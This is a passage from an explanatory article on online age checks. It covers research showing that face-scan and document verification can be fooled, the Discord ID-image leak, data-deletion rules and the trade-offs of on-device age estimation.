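The researchers first completed each provider's check honestly. They then tried to pass it using false faces, such as recorded or artificially altered images of adults, which they either showed to the camera or substituted for the camera's own picture. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries.

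All ten providers that offered face scans failed at least one test. Five accepted a false face in front of the camera, and nine accepted one when the researchers replaced the camera's video on a simulated phone. Some providers asked users to turn their head or change expression, but the request was always the same, so an attacker could prepare for it. Lavermicocca and colleagues judge that some of these methods are within reach of a determined teenager. Others take technical skill, but someone with that skill could package the method and sell it.

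Document checks, the fallback, did somewhat better. Eight providers accepted pictures of identity documents, and four of them passed a document that was clearly fake. A pass mark of 25 sends about 98 percent of the 17-year-olds in the earlier example to a second check, but this achieves little if the second check accepts an invented driving licence.

Many sites also made a successful check easy to share. The researchers tested 15 sites that store the result in a user account, and 13 of them let two devices on different networks watch at the same time. Only one of the 154 sites blocked the virtual private networks the researchers tried, and two more required a check regardless of the visitor's apparent location.

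The study shows that the checks can fail, but it doesn't measure how many minors get past them. Pornography sites may also choose cheaper and weaker providers than large chatbot companies do. The researchers name the 15 providers but don't say which result belongs to which, so outsiders can't tell how well each one did. They acknowledge that regulators may mainly want to stop casual access, for which a weak check can be enough, but argue that an easily evaded check may not justify the sensitive data it collects from adults. The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors go further and treat any method that minors can easily bypass as ineffective, according to Lueks and colleagues.

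Surveys of children give some idea of how many would try to evade an age check. In an Ofcom survey published in 2024, about a fifth of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over. Those children only had to enter a false birth date. A face scan would probably stop most of the younger ones, who look much younger than 25, but the survey can't show how many of the others would look for a way around it.

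### What leaked from Discord

Users of Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, could appeal a decision about their age by sending a picture of their identity document. In 2025 intruders broke into a system that an outside company used to handle customer support for Discord, and the pictures leaked. Discord said about 70,000 users may have had their ID images exposed.

The people most at risk from such a leak are those who failed the first check or otherwise had to dispute their age. A more accurate face scan reduces their number, but with a pass mark set at an estimated age of 25, many adults will still need a second check.

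Deletion rules help, but they are hard to apply to appeals. If a person has to review the picture, the company must keep it until the review is done, and perhaps longer if the user complains again. Liu and Scheffler found that 18 of the 25 US states with age-check laws for pornography prohibit keeping personal data after the check, while five prohibit keeping it at any time. Neither rule protects pictures that a support company has kept without anyone noticing.

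Selfies taken for age checks can also leak. Lavermicocca and colleagues cite earlier investigations which found that some age checks on European pornography sites streamed selfie videos to outside servers. In their own tests, one of the two most common providers compared returning users' faces with an earlier scan, which implies that it had kept data from that scan. Users had no practical way to verify the "double anonymity" that many sites offered, in which the provider doesn't learn which site the user visits and the site doesn't learn who the user is.

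If the 22-year-old could use a zero-knowledge proof of age after failing a face scan, the support company would have no picture that could leak. Most older adults could still use the face scan instead of installing a wallet.

### Scans that stay on the phone

A phone can also run the age estimation itself. It downloads the model, analyses the selfie and sends the service only an age or a yes-or-no answer. Incode released such a product in July 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device*). If it works as described, neither the provider nor the chatbot company ever has the picture, so neither can leak it in a breach or hand it over under a court order.

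It is harder to confirm that an app really works this way. Each party can check only part of the claim:

| Who checks | What they can find out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| User | How much data the phone sends | What an encrypted message contains |
| Independent auditor | What the audited version does with the picture | Whether a later update changes this |
| Apple or Google | Whether a genuine app is running on an unmodified phone | Whether the app's developer keeps its privacy promises |
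| Chatbot company | That it received a result | Whether the camera saw the user's own face |
| NIST | How accurate the submitted algorithm is on stored photos | What the finished product sends, or whether it uses the same algorithm |

Measuring the traffic would probably reveal an app that uploaded whole videos. It might miss one that uploaded only a list of numbers for recognizing the face later, because such a list can be only a few kilobytes. To rule that out, an auditor would have to examine the code and confirm that it matches the app on people's phones. Publishing the code would let anyone do this, but it would also help people defeat the liveness check.

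Processing on the phone also makes cheating easier, because someone who controls the phone may be able to change the result before it is sent. A provider that receives the video can check it for manipulation on its own server. The chatbot company could ask Apple or Google to confirm that the phone and app are genuine, but that would exclude some people with alternative operating systems, as it does with the EU app. For a chatbot without erotic content, a somewhat weaker check is probably worth accepting to avoid ever collecting the faces of millions of users. Processing on the phone won't help the 22-year-old, who will be rejected as often as she would be with processing on a server.
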